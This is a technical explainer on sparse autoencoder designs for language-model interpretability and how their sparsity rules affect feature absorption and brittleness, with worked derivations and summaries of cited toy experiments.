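# How Sparse Autoencoder Architecture and Sparsity Level Affect Feature Absorption and Brittleness

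## Sparse autoencoders, their variants and the two failures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. For each piece of text, the SAE represents the larger network's internal state as a short list of active units. Ideally, each unit stands for a single concept, such as a language or a grammatical role, so that a person could tell from the list what the network is representing.

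In practice, the units fall short in two ways. Some don't activate for cases that clearly fit their concept because a more specific unit partly represents that concept instead, which researchers call feature absorption. Others lose their meaning or usefulness after a change that should not matter, such as a different random seed for the training run, which is called brittleness. SAE designs differ mainly in how they determine which units can be active and how many, so the design is a plausible cause of both failures.

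### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the vector that successive layers read from and add to. In some other parts of a layer, each number is the output of one neuron, so one could try to interpret the vector by finding out what each neuron responds to.

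Interpreting a model one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another, in a small language model trained for the paper, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing that one is active.

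The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here means any concept or direction that the studied model itself represents. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that gives each feature its own direction can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many of them. The features interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as only a few are present at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks. It describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but expresses much less confidence that the geometry and learning dynamics it reports will do so.

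Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This can happen because responding to several features can improve a neuron's usefulness for prediction. For example, a model might have one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's expected prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Whatever causes polysemanticity, individual neurons are the wrong unit for interpreting the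 model.

If features are directions, dictionary learning is a way to find them. The technique, which has roots in signal processing and 1990s vision research, represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned set, with most weights at zero. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums produce the same vector, so the method needs this sparsity requirement to narrow them down.

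Classical algorithms solve a new optimisation problem for every vector. An SAE instead passes each vector once through a trained encoder, which is fast enough for billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently took the same approach.

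### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$, which has $n$ entries, by a matrix and adds a bias. The result is one number per hidden unit, the pre-activation. A rule $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the rest:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

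The hidden units of an SAE are called latents. Latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and fires when $f_i$ is above zero. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by $f_i$. Many papers also call latents "features", which obscures the question of whether the latents in the SAE match the features in the model under study.

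Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises activity among the latents, $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term that only some designs need.

The width of a trained SAE is its number of latents, $m$, which is normally several times $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. According to Barez and colleagues, L0 values between 32 and 150 are common.

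A low L0 means high sparsity, but papers do not always use the terms consistently. For instance, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, call their setting with the fewest active latents, 16 per token, "the lowest sparsity setting". It is therefore safer to state the L0.

Reconstruction fidelity is commonly measured either by the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ or by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model and checking how much worse its predictions become. Predictions can become much worse even when the score on the second measure looks good. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale, where zero corresponds to deleting the activations, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. At a given width and with a given training method, a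 lower L0 usually reduces fidelity, and most designs after the original were attempts to lessen this tradeoff.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty, and why activations shrink

The original design takes the simplest rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$f_i = \max(a_i, 0), \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_1 = \sum_i f_i$$

An SAE needs a sparsity penalty because ReLU alone does not make it sparse. The natural penalty is L0, the number of active latents, but a small change in a positive activation does not change L0, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. Designers instead penalize the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, which has a nonzero slope wherever an activation is positive. Training could still halve this penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without changing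 the reconstruction or the number of active latents. To prevent this, designers fix the length of each decoder direction at one or weight each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The substitute charges for the wrong thing. What ought to cost something is the use of a latent, and L1 also charges for how strongly the latent fires. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives the consequence in the smallest possible case. Suppose there is one feature in one dimension, with value 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and one latent with a decoder weight of 1. When the feature is present and the latent fires with strength $f$, the loss is

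$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative is zero at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the activation that minimizes this loss is lower than the feature's true strength of 1. More generally, if the feature has strength $g$ and the loss averages the squared error over $n$ dimensions, the optimal activation is $g - \lambda n/2$. The penalty therefore reduces every activation by the same amount, and a feature weaker than that amount gets an activation of zero.

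This is L1 shrinkage. The same post reports comparing the lengths of reconstructions and original vectors for ReLU SAEs trained on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original length. The derivation implies that how often a feature occurs should make no difference, but in the trained SAEs it mattered a good deal.

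Rescaling the activations after training only partly corrects the effect of the L1 penalty. In the post, freezing the encoder and retraining the decoder and a scaling factor per latent without the penalty reduced the squared error by about 9% and the excess in the language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 24%. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents in trained ReLU SAEs fixed and solved for the best possible activation strengths, which closed only part of the gap to their own design. Training with an L1 penalty may therefore give an SAE worse directions as well as weaker activations.

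### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a ReLU SAE does two jobs at once: it decides which latents are active and how strongly each fires. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each job its own path so that the penalty would touch only the decision:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

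The bracket is 1 where the gate value is positive and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The gate path therefore determines which latents are active, and the magnitude path sets their strength.

A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, which means that a penalty on the switch itself could not train the gate. The loss works on the positive part of the gate values:

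$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

The last term is the auxiliary loss, which measures how well the gate values alone reconstruct $x$ through a copy of the decoder that this term does not update. This keeps the gate open for latents that matter. Without it, training would push all gate values down, because the L1 penalty would be the only term that depends smoothly on them. L1 still shrinks the gate values, but their magnitudes are not used in the final reconstruction.

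Because both paths share the same encoder directions up to a scaling factor per latent, the second path adds only two parameters per latent to the original design, though each training step takes about 50% more computation. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the gated design produced reconstructions of the right length and needed roughly half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. They also had people rate randomly chosen latents from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable) without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the confidence interval extended down to zero, so the gain in interpretability was small, if there was any.

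### JumpReLU SAEs

With shared encoder directions, the gate amounts to a threshold, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built an SAE on the threshold directly. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_0$$

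Pre-activations below the threshold are set to zero, and those above it are left unchanged. A ReLU SAE can also remove weak, spurious pre-activations by lowering the encoder bias, but this lowers the genuine ones too.

The penalty is the number of active latents, so a latent that fires at strength 10 adds as much to the penalty as one that fires at strength 1. For any single vector, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes neither the count nor the reconstruction, which is the difficulty that led earlier designers to use L1. Averaged over many vectors, the change does have an effect, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly puts some of these below the threshold, which lowers the count and raises the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the balance between these two effects from the pre-activations in a narrow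 window around the threshold, then use the estimate in gradient descent as if it were the true gradient. This method is called a straight-through estimator. The threshold settles where a borderline activation reduces the reconstruction error by about $\lambda$, the penalty for one active latent. All the other parameters are trained only for reconstruction.

The practical drawback is that researchers cannot set the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE in advance. They have to train several with different values of $\lambda$ and measure the L0 of each, so the L0 values in "equal L0" comparisons are often only approximately equal.

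### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE, which takes up a 2013 idea by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and zeroes the rest:

$$f = \text{TopK}(a), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The setting $k$ now determines L0 directly, and there is no shrinkage because magnitudes are not penalized. Unlike the auxiliary loss in gated SAEs, the one here addresses dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether. At each training step, it trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the active latents' remaining error. This matters in wide SAEs. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in these experiments, while with this loss and careful encoder initialization, 7% were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents.

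TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. Gao and colleagues themselves named this as a likely weakness. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary by token but averages $k$. Some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the low counts came from the token that marks the start of each text, which has little content to encode.

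After training, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so BatchTopK SAEs switch to one fixed threshold for all latents. This threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

### One token through each rule

If four latents have pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, ReLU removes only the negative one, leaving three latents active. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 and TopK with $k=2$ both keep only 3.0 and 1.2, unchanged.

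JumpReLU and TopK agree here only because of the numbers chosen. If the second pre-activation were 0.8, JumpReLU would keep only the 3.0, while TopK would still keep two latents. If the third were 1.1, JumpReLU would keep three, while TopK would discard a latent that fires almost as strongly as the weaker of the two it keeps. With BatchTopK, the number of latents kept for a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose the original token is batched with a second one whose pre-activations are 2.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 0.1, again with $k=2$. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values, which are 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3, so the original token keeps one latent and the second token keeps three.

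ReLU can reach the sparser result only by shifting every value down. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the familiar encoders by taking a single step towards solving the classical problem of minimising reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty. An L1 penalty yields a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$, which lowers every surviving value by $\lambda$. An L0 penalty yields a JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, and a hard cap on the number of active latents yields TopK. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L1 and L0 encoders keep the same latents in the example, but L1 shrinks their values to 2.5 and 0.7, while L0, whose threshold is then 1, leaves them at 3.0 and 1.2.

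| Rule | What the training loss charges for | How one sets L0 | What survives of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sum of activation magnitudes (L1) | Indirectly, through λ | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 |
| Gated | Sum of positive gate values | Indirectly, through λ | Depends on the gate |
| JumpReLU | Number of active latents (L0) | Indirectly, through λ | 3.0, 1.2 (threshold 1) |
| TopK | Nothing; a fixed cap per token | Directly, k for every token | 3.0, 1.2 (k = 2) |
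| BatchTopK | Nothing; a fixed budget per batch | Directly, k on average | Depends on the batch |

All five rules allow only non-negative activations, so an SAE needs two latents to represent an axis with two opposite ends, such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues set out to remove this restriction. Matryoshka SAEs, a more recent family, train nested dictionaries of increasing width without changing the sparsity rule.

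People who use pretrained SAEs are using a rule chosen by whoever trained them. Barez and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, the large public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and that Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1, uses TopK. A difference between the two collections could come from the rule or from the language model, and comparing the collections alone cannot establish which.

### The reconstruction race of 2024

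For a time, researchers compared the designs only by their fidelity at a given L0. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with 32,768 latents and found that, at equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and about as well as gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU grew with width. TopK also harmed GPT-2 small's predictions least when they put the reconstructions back into the model. A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU consistently beat gated SAEs and matched or beat TopK. By December, Bussmann and colleagues had reported that BatchTopK outperformed TopK on two models. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every setting, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at $k=16$.

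Good reconstruction at a low L0 does not show that an SAE's latents are any good. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could hold a latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly at the lowest possible L0, but its latents would explain nothing. Their own tests of latent quality gave conflicting results on whether L0 should be higher or lower. With more active latents, simple token patterns explained the latents less well, but individual latents became better detectors of labelled concepts, up to a point. Barez and colleagues report in their review that gains in reconstruction do not reliably carry over to practical tasks. They also warn that two SAEs of the same design can differ substantially when only the seed differs, and that few published comparisons check whether the gap between designs is larger than that.

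### Absorption and splitting

In absorption, a latent is misleading even though the autoencoder has good reconstruction and low L0. Absorption arises between features that form a hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which named the phenomenon, calls one feature the parent and another the child if the parent is present whenever the child is. In its standard example, "starts with S" is the parent and the word "short" is the child.

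Let $p$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $c$ its direction for "short". On the token "short", the activation vector contains $p + c$. An SAE with one latent for $p$ and one for $c$ reconstructs this by firing both, which is the solution a human reader would want. If the decoder direction of the "short" latent is instead $p + c$, that latent reconstructs the vector equally well by itself, using one active latent instead of two. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. It still fires on other words that start with S, so anyone who looks through its examples will label it "starts with S", even though it doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", absorption lowers the training loss.

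They found the same arrangement in a real SAE, from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a fairly good detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085 fires on that word and on variants such as "SHORT".

To test whether latent 1085 carried the missing information, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to get an independent estimate of the "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085 points along that direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510, but it fires on "short" with about five times the usual strength, so it contributes about the same amount. Switching it off sharply weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the probe's direction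 from latent 1085, switching the latent off made no significant difference. This control makes the case convincing because it rules out the possibility that the latent mattered for some other reason to do with the word.

Absorption causes false negatives that are hard to foresee. The typical examples of latent 6510 give no sign that it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues note that this would be serious when detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, because a monitor that relies on a single latent would miss any cases that a more specific latent has absorbed.

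A rough measure of absorption is the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. If a latent for "starts with S" misses three out of ten words that start with S, and more specific latents cover all three, absorption is 30%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses this example to explain the absorption score in SAEBench, the most widely used suite of SAE quality tests. The paper interprets the SAEBench results as showing high absorption at low L0, as we would expect from the count of active latents in the "short" example.

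Feature splitting looks similar but is often harmless. One concept divides among several narrower latents, typically in a wider SAE. For example, "math" splits into algebra, geometry and so on. In a layer-0 SAE for the same Gemma model, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". A reader can identify both and add them together to recover the letter. For some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent.

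A practical test based on this is to train a classifier on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and look for a jump in accuracy. The jump is clear with the two "L" latents. With absorption, accuracy would barely increase, because adding the "short" latent to a detector for "starts with S" recovers little beyond that one word.

Splitting becomes a problem when no latent for the general concept remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, although the language model may well use that category. Anyone who searches for a punctuation latent will notice that it is missing. Absorption is harder to notice because the same search finds a latent that seems to be the right one.

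### What "brittle" can mean

Papers on SAEs use "brittle", "unstable" and "not robust" for several different failures. In each, a latent loses its meaning or usefulness after a change that should make no difference, whether to the random seed, the text, a detail of the input, or the model being studied.

The seed fixes an SAE's random starting weights and often the order of its training data. If latents were just the language model's own features, two SAEs that differ only in seed would learn much the same latents. Cross-seed sharing measures this as the share of latents whose decoder direction nearly matches one in the other SAE. Barez and colleagues report that it is often below 50%, and that frequent, clear-cut latents are more likely to recur than rare ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also starts from the observation that latents vary substantially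 with seed and training choices. Theory gives some reason to expect this, because dictionary learning is guaranteed to find the true directions only when they are nearly orthogonal, and in large language models they probably are not.

A change of text means applying the same SAE to text unlike its training corpus. A latent that detects a concept well in web pages may do poorly on another kind of writing. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) mostly mean this when they call SAE latents brittle in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. They connect it with absorption because they think SAEs learn which tokens happen to occur together in the training text.

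A narrower kind of brittleness occurs when a small edit to the input, such as rewording a prompt or changing a few characters, preserves the meaning but changes which latents fire. The edit may be accidental, or an adversary may choose it to affect a particular latent. The edited text is still of a familiar kind, so an SAE that does well on a new corpus may still fail this way.

The studied model can also change when developers fine-tune it or prune it (delete weights to make it smaller and faster). An SAE trained before the change then receives activation vectors that differ from those it was trained on, and its latents may no longer pick out the same features. An SAE that stops working after such changes has to be retrained each time. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* examines the case of pruning.

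A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another, and none of the tests reliably indicates absorption. If the training loss favours the solution in which "short" absorbs "starts with S", SAEs trained from different seeds may well all learn that solution. Their "starts with S" latents would match closely, giving high cross-seed sharing, but none would fire on the word "short". Conversely, a latent that appears under only one seed may detect its concept reliably in any text.

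## Why sparsity rewards absorption, in proofs and toy models

The "short" example shows how absorption increases sparsity, since one active latent represents what would otherwise take two. How much this lowers an SAE's training loss depends on what the loss penalizes, which differs between designs. A case with one parent feature, one child feature and two latents is small enough to work out by hand.

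### What two latents cost

We assume that $p$ and $c$, the directions for "starts with S" and "short", are perpendicular and have length 1, and that each feature has strength 1 when it is present. Together, the two features then contribute $p$ to the activation vector for a word such as "sun", $p + c$ for "short", and zero for words that start with another letter.

The SAE has one latent per feature, with decoder directions of length 1. Let $\delta$ stand for the share of the parent's direction that the child latent has taken over, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption):

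$$d_{\text{parent}} = p, \qquad d_{\text{child}} = \frac{c + \delta p}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

To rebuild $p + c$, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which supplies all of $c$ and a share $\delta$ of $p$. The parent latent supplies the rest of $p$ by firing at $1-\delta$. On "sun", the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent stays off. Reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity term of the loss can favour one value over another. On "short", the L1 cost is

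$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

| Absorption on "short" | Parent latent fires at | Child latent fires at | L1 cost | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Complete (δ = 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty keeps falling as absorption goes from none to complete, steeply at first and then more gently. L0, the number of active latents, stays at 2 until the parent latent becomes inactive, then drops to 1. An L1 penalty therefore rewards every increase in absorption, while an L0 penalty rewards only complete absorption. This contrast comes from a derivation for two idealised latents, not from measurement.

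The proof by Chanin and colleagues uses the same family of solutions but lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer as absorption increases. Their L1 penalty is $2-\delta$, which gives 2, 1.5 and 1 for the three rows of the table. With decoder directions of fixed length, complete absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 0.59 instead of 1.

Absorption lowers the loss only on tokens that contain the child feature. If these make up a share $q$ of all tokens, complete absorption lowers the average loss by about $0.59\lambda q$, so the reduction is small when the child is rare. In this idealised case, complete absorption still has the lowest loss of these solutions for any positive $\lambda$. A weaker penalty, which allows a higher L0, reduces the incentive to absorb but does not reverse it.

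### How the incentive differs between designs

The L1 arithmetic applies directly to ReLU SAEs. It should also apply to gated SAEs, because their L1 penalty applies to gate values that must also reconstruct the input.

A JumpReLU SAE, which pays $\lambda$ per active latent, can also accept a small error in exchange for switching a latent off. If the parent latent stays off on "short", the best that the child latent can do alone leaves a squared error of

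$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

This error is 1 without absorption, 0.2 at half absorption and 0 at complete absorption. Silencing the parent latent lowers the loss once the error is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that happens at $\delta \approx 0.63$. A small increase in absorption doesn't lower the loss below this point, but above it, each increase reduces the error.

In a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, the sparsity level determines whether training favours absorption. Absorption only frees a slot, which helps only if another feature on the same token lacks one. If $k$ is large enough for every feature present, the loss is the same with and without absorption. If $k$ is too small, some latent has to drop out. If the parent latent drops out on "short", the remaining error is $p$, and gradient descent reduces it by turning the child latent's decoder direction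 towards $p$, which is how absorption begins.

### Toy runs with four and twelve features

A derivation shows which solution has the lowest loss, but not whether training finds it. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features that had mutually perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Every feature had strength 1 when present. One was present in 25% of the samples, and each of the other three in 5%. They used 100 million such samples to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty.

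When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, with one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then changed only one of the rarer features, so that it never occurred without the common one, though it still appeared in 5% of samples. The latent for the common feature (the parent) stopped firing whenever the rarer feature (the child) was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The latents for the other two features, which were still independent, remained perfect.

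The design rules out the usual explanations for a poor SAE. There were enough latents for all the features, and the features did not interfere with one another. The SAE had also learned the right answer in the same setup without the hierarchy.

They then repeated the test without an L1 term, using a BatchTopK SAE. TopK-style designs are hard to test on so few features, because a $k$ that is large relative to the size of the SAE produces wrong latents for reasons other than absorption. This run therefore used 12 features. The parent was present in 40% of samples, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all samples. The SAE again showed a clear absorption pattern.

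On average, $0.4 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features are present per sample, so the $k$ of 2 given in the paper's text is slightly too small for each to have an active latent. (A figure caption gives 12, but a $k$ that large would hardly constrain the SAE.) With complete absorption, the child's samples need one latent fewer, and the average falls to 1.90, which fits. At $k=3$, both solutions would fit and absorption would lose this advantage. The run therefore shows that absorption does not require an L1 penalty, but only for a $k$ between the two averages, where absorption helps.

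### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, absorption was incomplete, which they call partial absorption. On samples where both features had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.9, its latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire.

The formulas above reproduce these values with $\delta = 0.78$. The child latent adds a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. The parent latent cannot subtract, because activations are never negative, so the reconstruction contains too much of $p$ whenever the parent is weaker than 0.78. Complete absorption would cause that error on about half of the child's samples. The SAE in this run learned only partial absorption, which still gave an L1 penalty of 1.49 instead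 of 2.

An SAE penalized for the number of active latents would probably treat the same data differently. The parent latent's weak activation of 0.22 removes a squared error of only about 0.03, but it adds as much to the penalty as any other active latent. With any $\lambda$ above about 0.03, a JumpReLU SAE with these decoder directions would therefore have a lower loss if the parent latent stayed off. The derivation suggests that L1 designs should produce many parent latents that fire too weakly, while count-based designs should produce more that do not fire at all. Chanin and colleagues did not run this comparison.

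Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy has some exceptions. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. On samples with both features, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.33$. The child latent makes an error whenever the child occurs alone, because it adds part of the absent parent feature. For small $\delta$, that error grows with $\delta^2$, while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows in proportion to $\delta$. Some absorption therefore lowers the total loss at any L1 penalty, and a stronger penalty favors more absorption. In a version of this run posted on a forum, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the parent latent from firing when both features were present.

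The sparsity level matters more when the child feature can occur without its parent, because a weaker penalty then reduces the optimal amount of absorption towards zero. If the child never occurs without its parent and feature strengths are fixed, complete absorption is optimal however weak the penalty is.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) draws a similar distinction from a more general analysis of when a set of directions is a local optimum, meaning that no small change lowers the loss. In dictionary learning, the stable features are those where switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Even highly correlated features can meet this condition. A strict parent and child cannot, because the child must be zero whenever the parent is, so on this account correlation alone does less damage than strict implication.

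### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption creates a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. The parent latent's decoder direction is $p$, but its encoder has to respond to $p - \delta c$ so that the latent weakens when the child appears. The child latent's encoder responds to $c$, but its decoder adds $c + \delta p$. This suggests tying the encoder and decoder weights as a remedy, so that each latent uses the same direction for both. A tied child latent whose direction contained some of $p$ would tend to fire on "sun" as well as "short", losing the gain in sparsity.

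Tying solved the problem in the four-feature experiment. *Broken Latents*, a forum post that follows up the absorption paper, recounts this result but reports that tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, still showed problematic patterns that looked like absorption or something close to it.

To find out why, the researchers returned to artificial data and varied the number of latents. Tying worked very well when there were more latents than features. In one test, they trained SAEs with eight latents on data with four independent features. The untied SAE used its spare capacity to learn a duplicate latent and a latent for two of the features occurring together. This combined latent reduces activity in the same way as absorption, but without any hierarchy among the features. The tied SAE learned the four features and left its other latents dead. It also correctly recovered a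 parent feature and its two children.

Tying failed when there were fewer latents than features, in a toy model with 20 features and five latents. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs represented the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The researchers then made a sixth, less important feature the parent of two of these five. The tied SAE had no latent left for the parent, so it mixed part of the parent's direction into both child latents. Each child latent also gained a negative component of the other child, probably to avoid counting the parent twice when both fired.

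This resembles feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. It is not strictly absorption, because there was no parent latent to stop firing, but it causes a similar problem for interpretation, since a direction that looks like one feature contains part of another. *Broken Latents* describes a shortage of latents as almost certain in SAEs trained on language models, which would explain why the remedy worked on toy data but not on Gemma.

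A penalty that forces decoder directions apart would not have helped in this example, because the mixed latents were already perpendicular to one another. A mixed latent fires strongly on its main feature and weakly on the parent alone, so the researchers instead penalised overlap between a latent's direction and any input on which it fired below 70% of its usual maximum. This restored clean latents in the toy setting, but when the parent was the most important feature, the SAE left it out. The researchers struggled to make the method work on real language models, and suspect that strong and weak activations overlap too much there to separate with a threshold.

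### A lemma for L1 and TopK

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a regulariser against absorption, states the general claim in Lemma 4.1: when reconstruction is equally good, both L1 and TopK strictly favour splitting and absorption over the ideal decomposition. The paper attributes this to the fact that both rules act on each sample separately, so nothing in the loss rewards using the same latent for the same feature across samples.

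The L1 half of the proof extends the calculation above to features of any strength. Let the parent have strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, and let $\alpha$ be the degree of absorption, with 0 for none and 1 for complete. On samples with both features, the two latents together cost

$$(1-\alpha)z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

The square root is the length of the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are $\alpha z_1$ and $z_2$, so it is less than their sum. The total is therefore less than $z_1 + z_2$ for every $\alpha$ above zero. The table shows the values when both strengths are 1.

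In the general form, the L1 incentive also depends on the features' relative strengths. Complete absorption lowers the L1 norm by $z_1 + z_2 - \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$. For a parent of strength 1, that is about 0.10 if the child has strength 0.1, and 0.84 if it has strength 3. Under a penalty that counts active latents, absorption saves exactly one latent in both cases. L1 therefore rewards absorption by weak children much less than a count does, though the two savings are in different units.

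The TopK half of the proof shows less than the lemma's wording suggests. It establishes that $\alpha=1$ needs one active latent where $\alpha=0$ needs two, but it doesn't address the values in between, where both latents are still active and the count is unchanged. It therefore doesn't show that sparsity rewards gradual increases in $\alpha$. It also assumes that the SAE can use the freed slot for something else.

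Both halves of the lemma assume equal reconstruction, which requires the second latent to reproduce $\alpha z_1$ of the parent's direction and $z_2$ of the child's with a single decoder direction. This is possible on every sample only if the ratio of $z_1$ to $z_2$ is constant. The toy run with varying strengths breaks this condition, and absorption there reached only 0.78. The lemma also covers only two latents, so it leaves out competition from the thousands of others in a real SAE.

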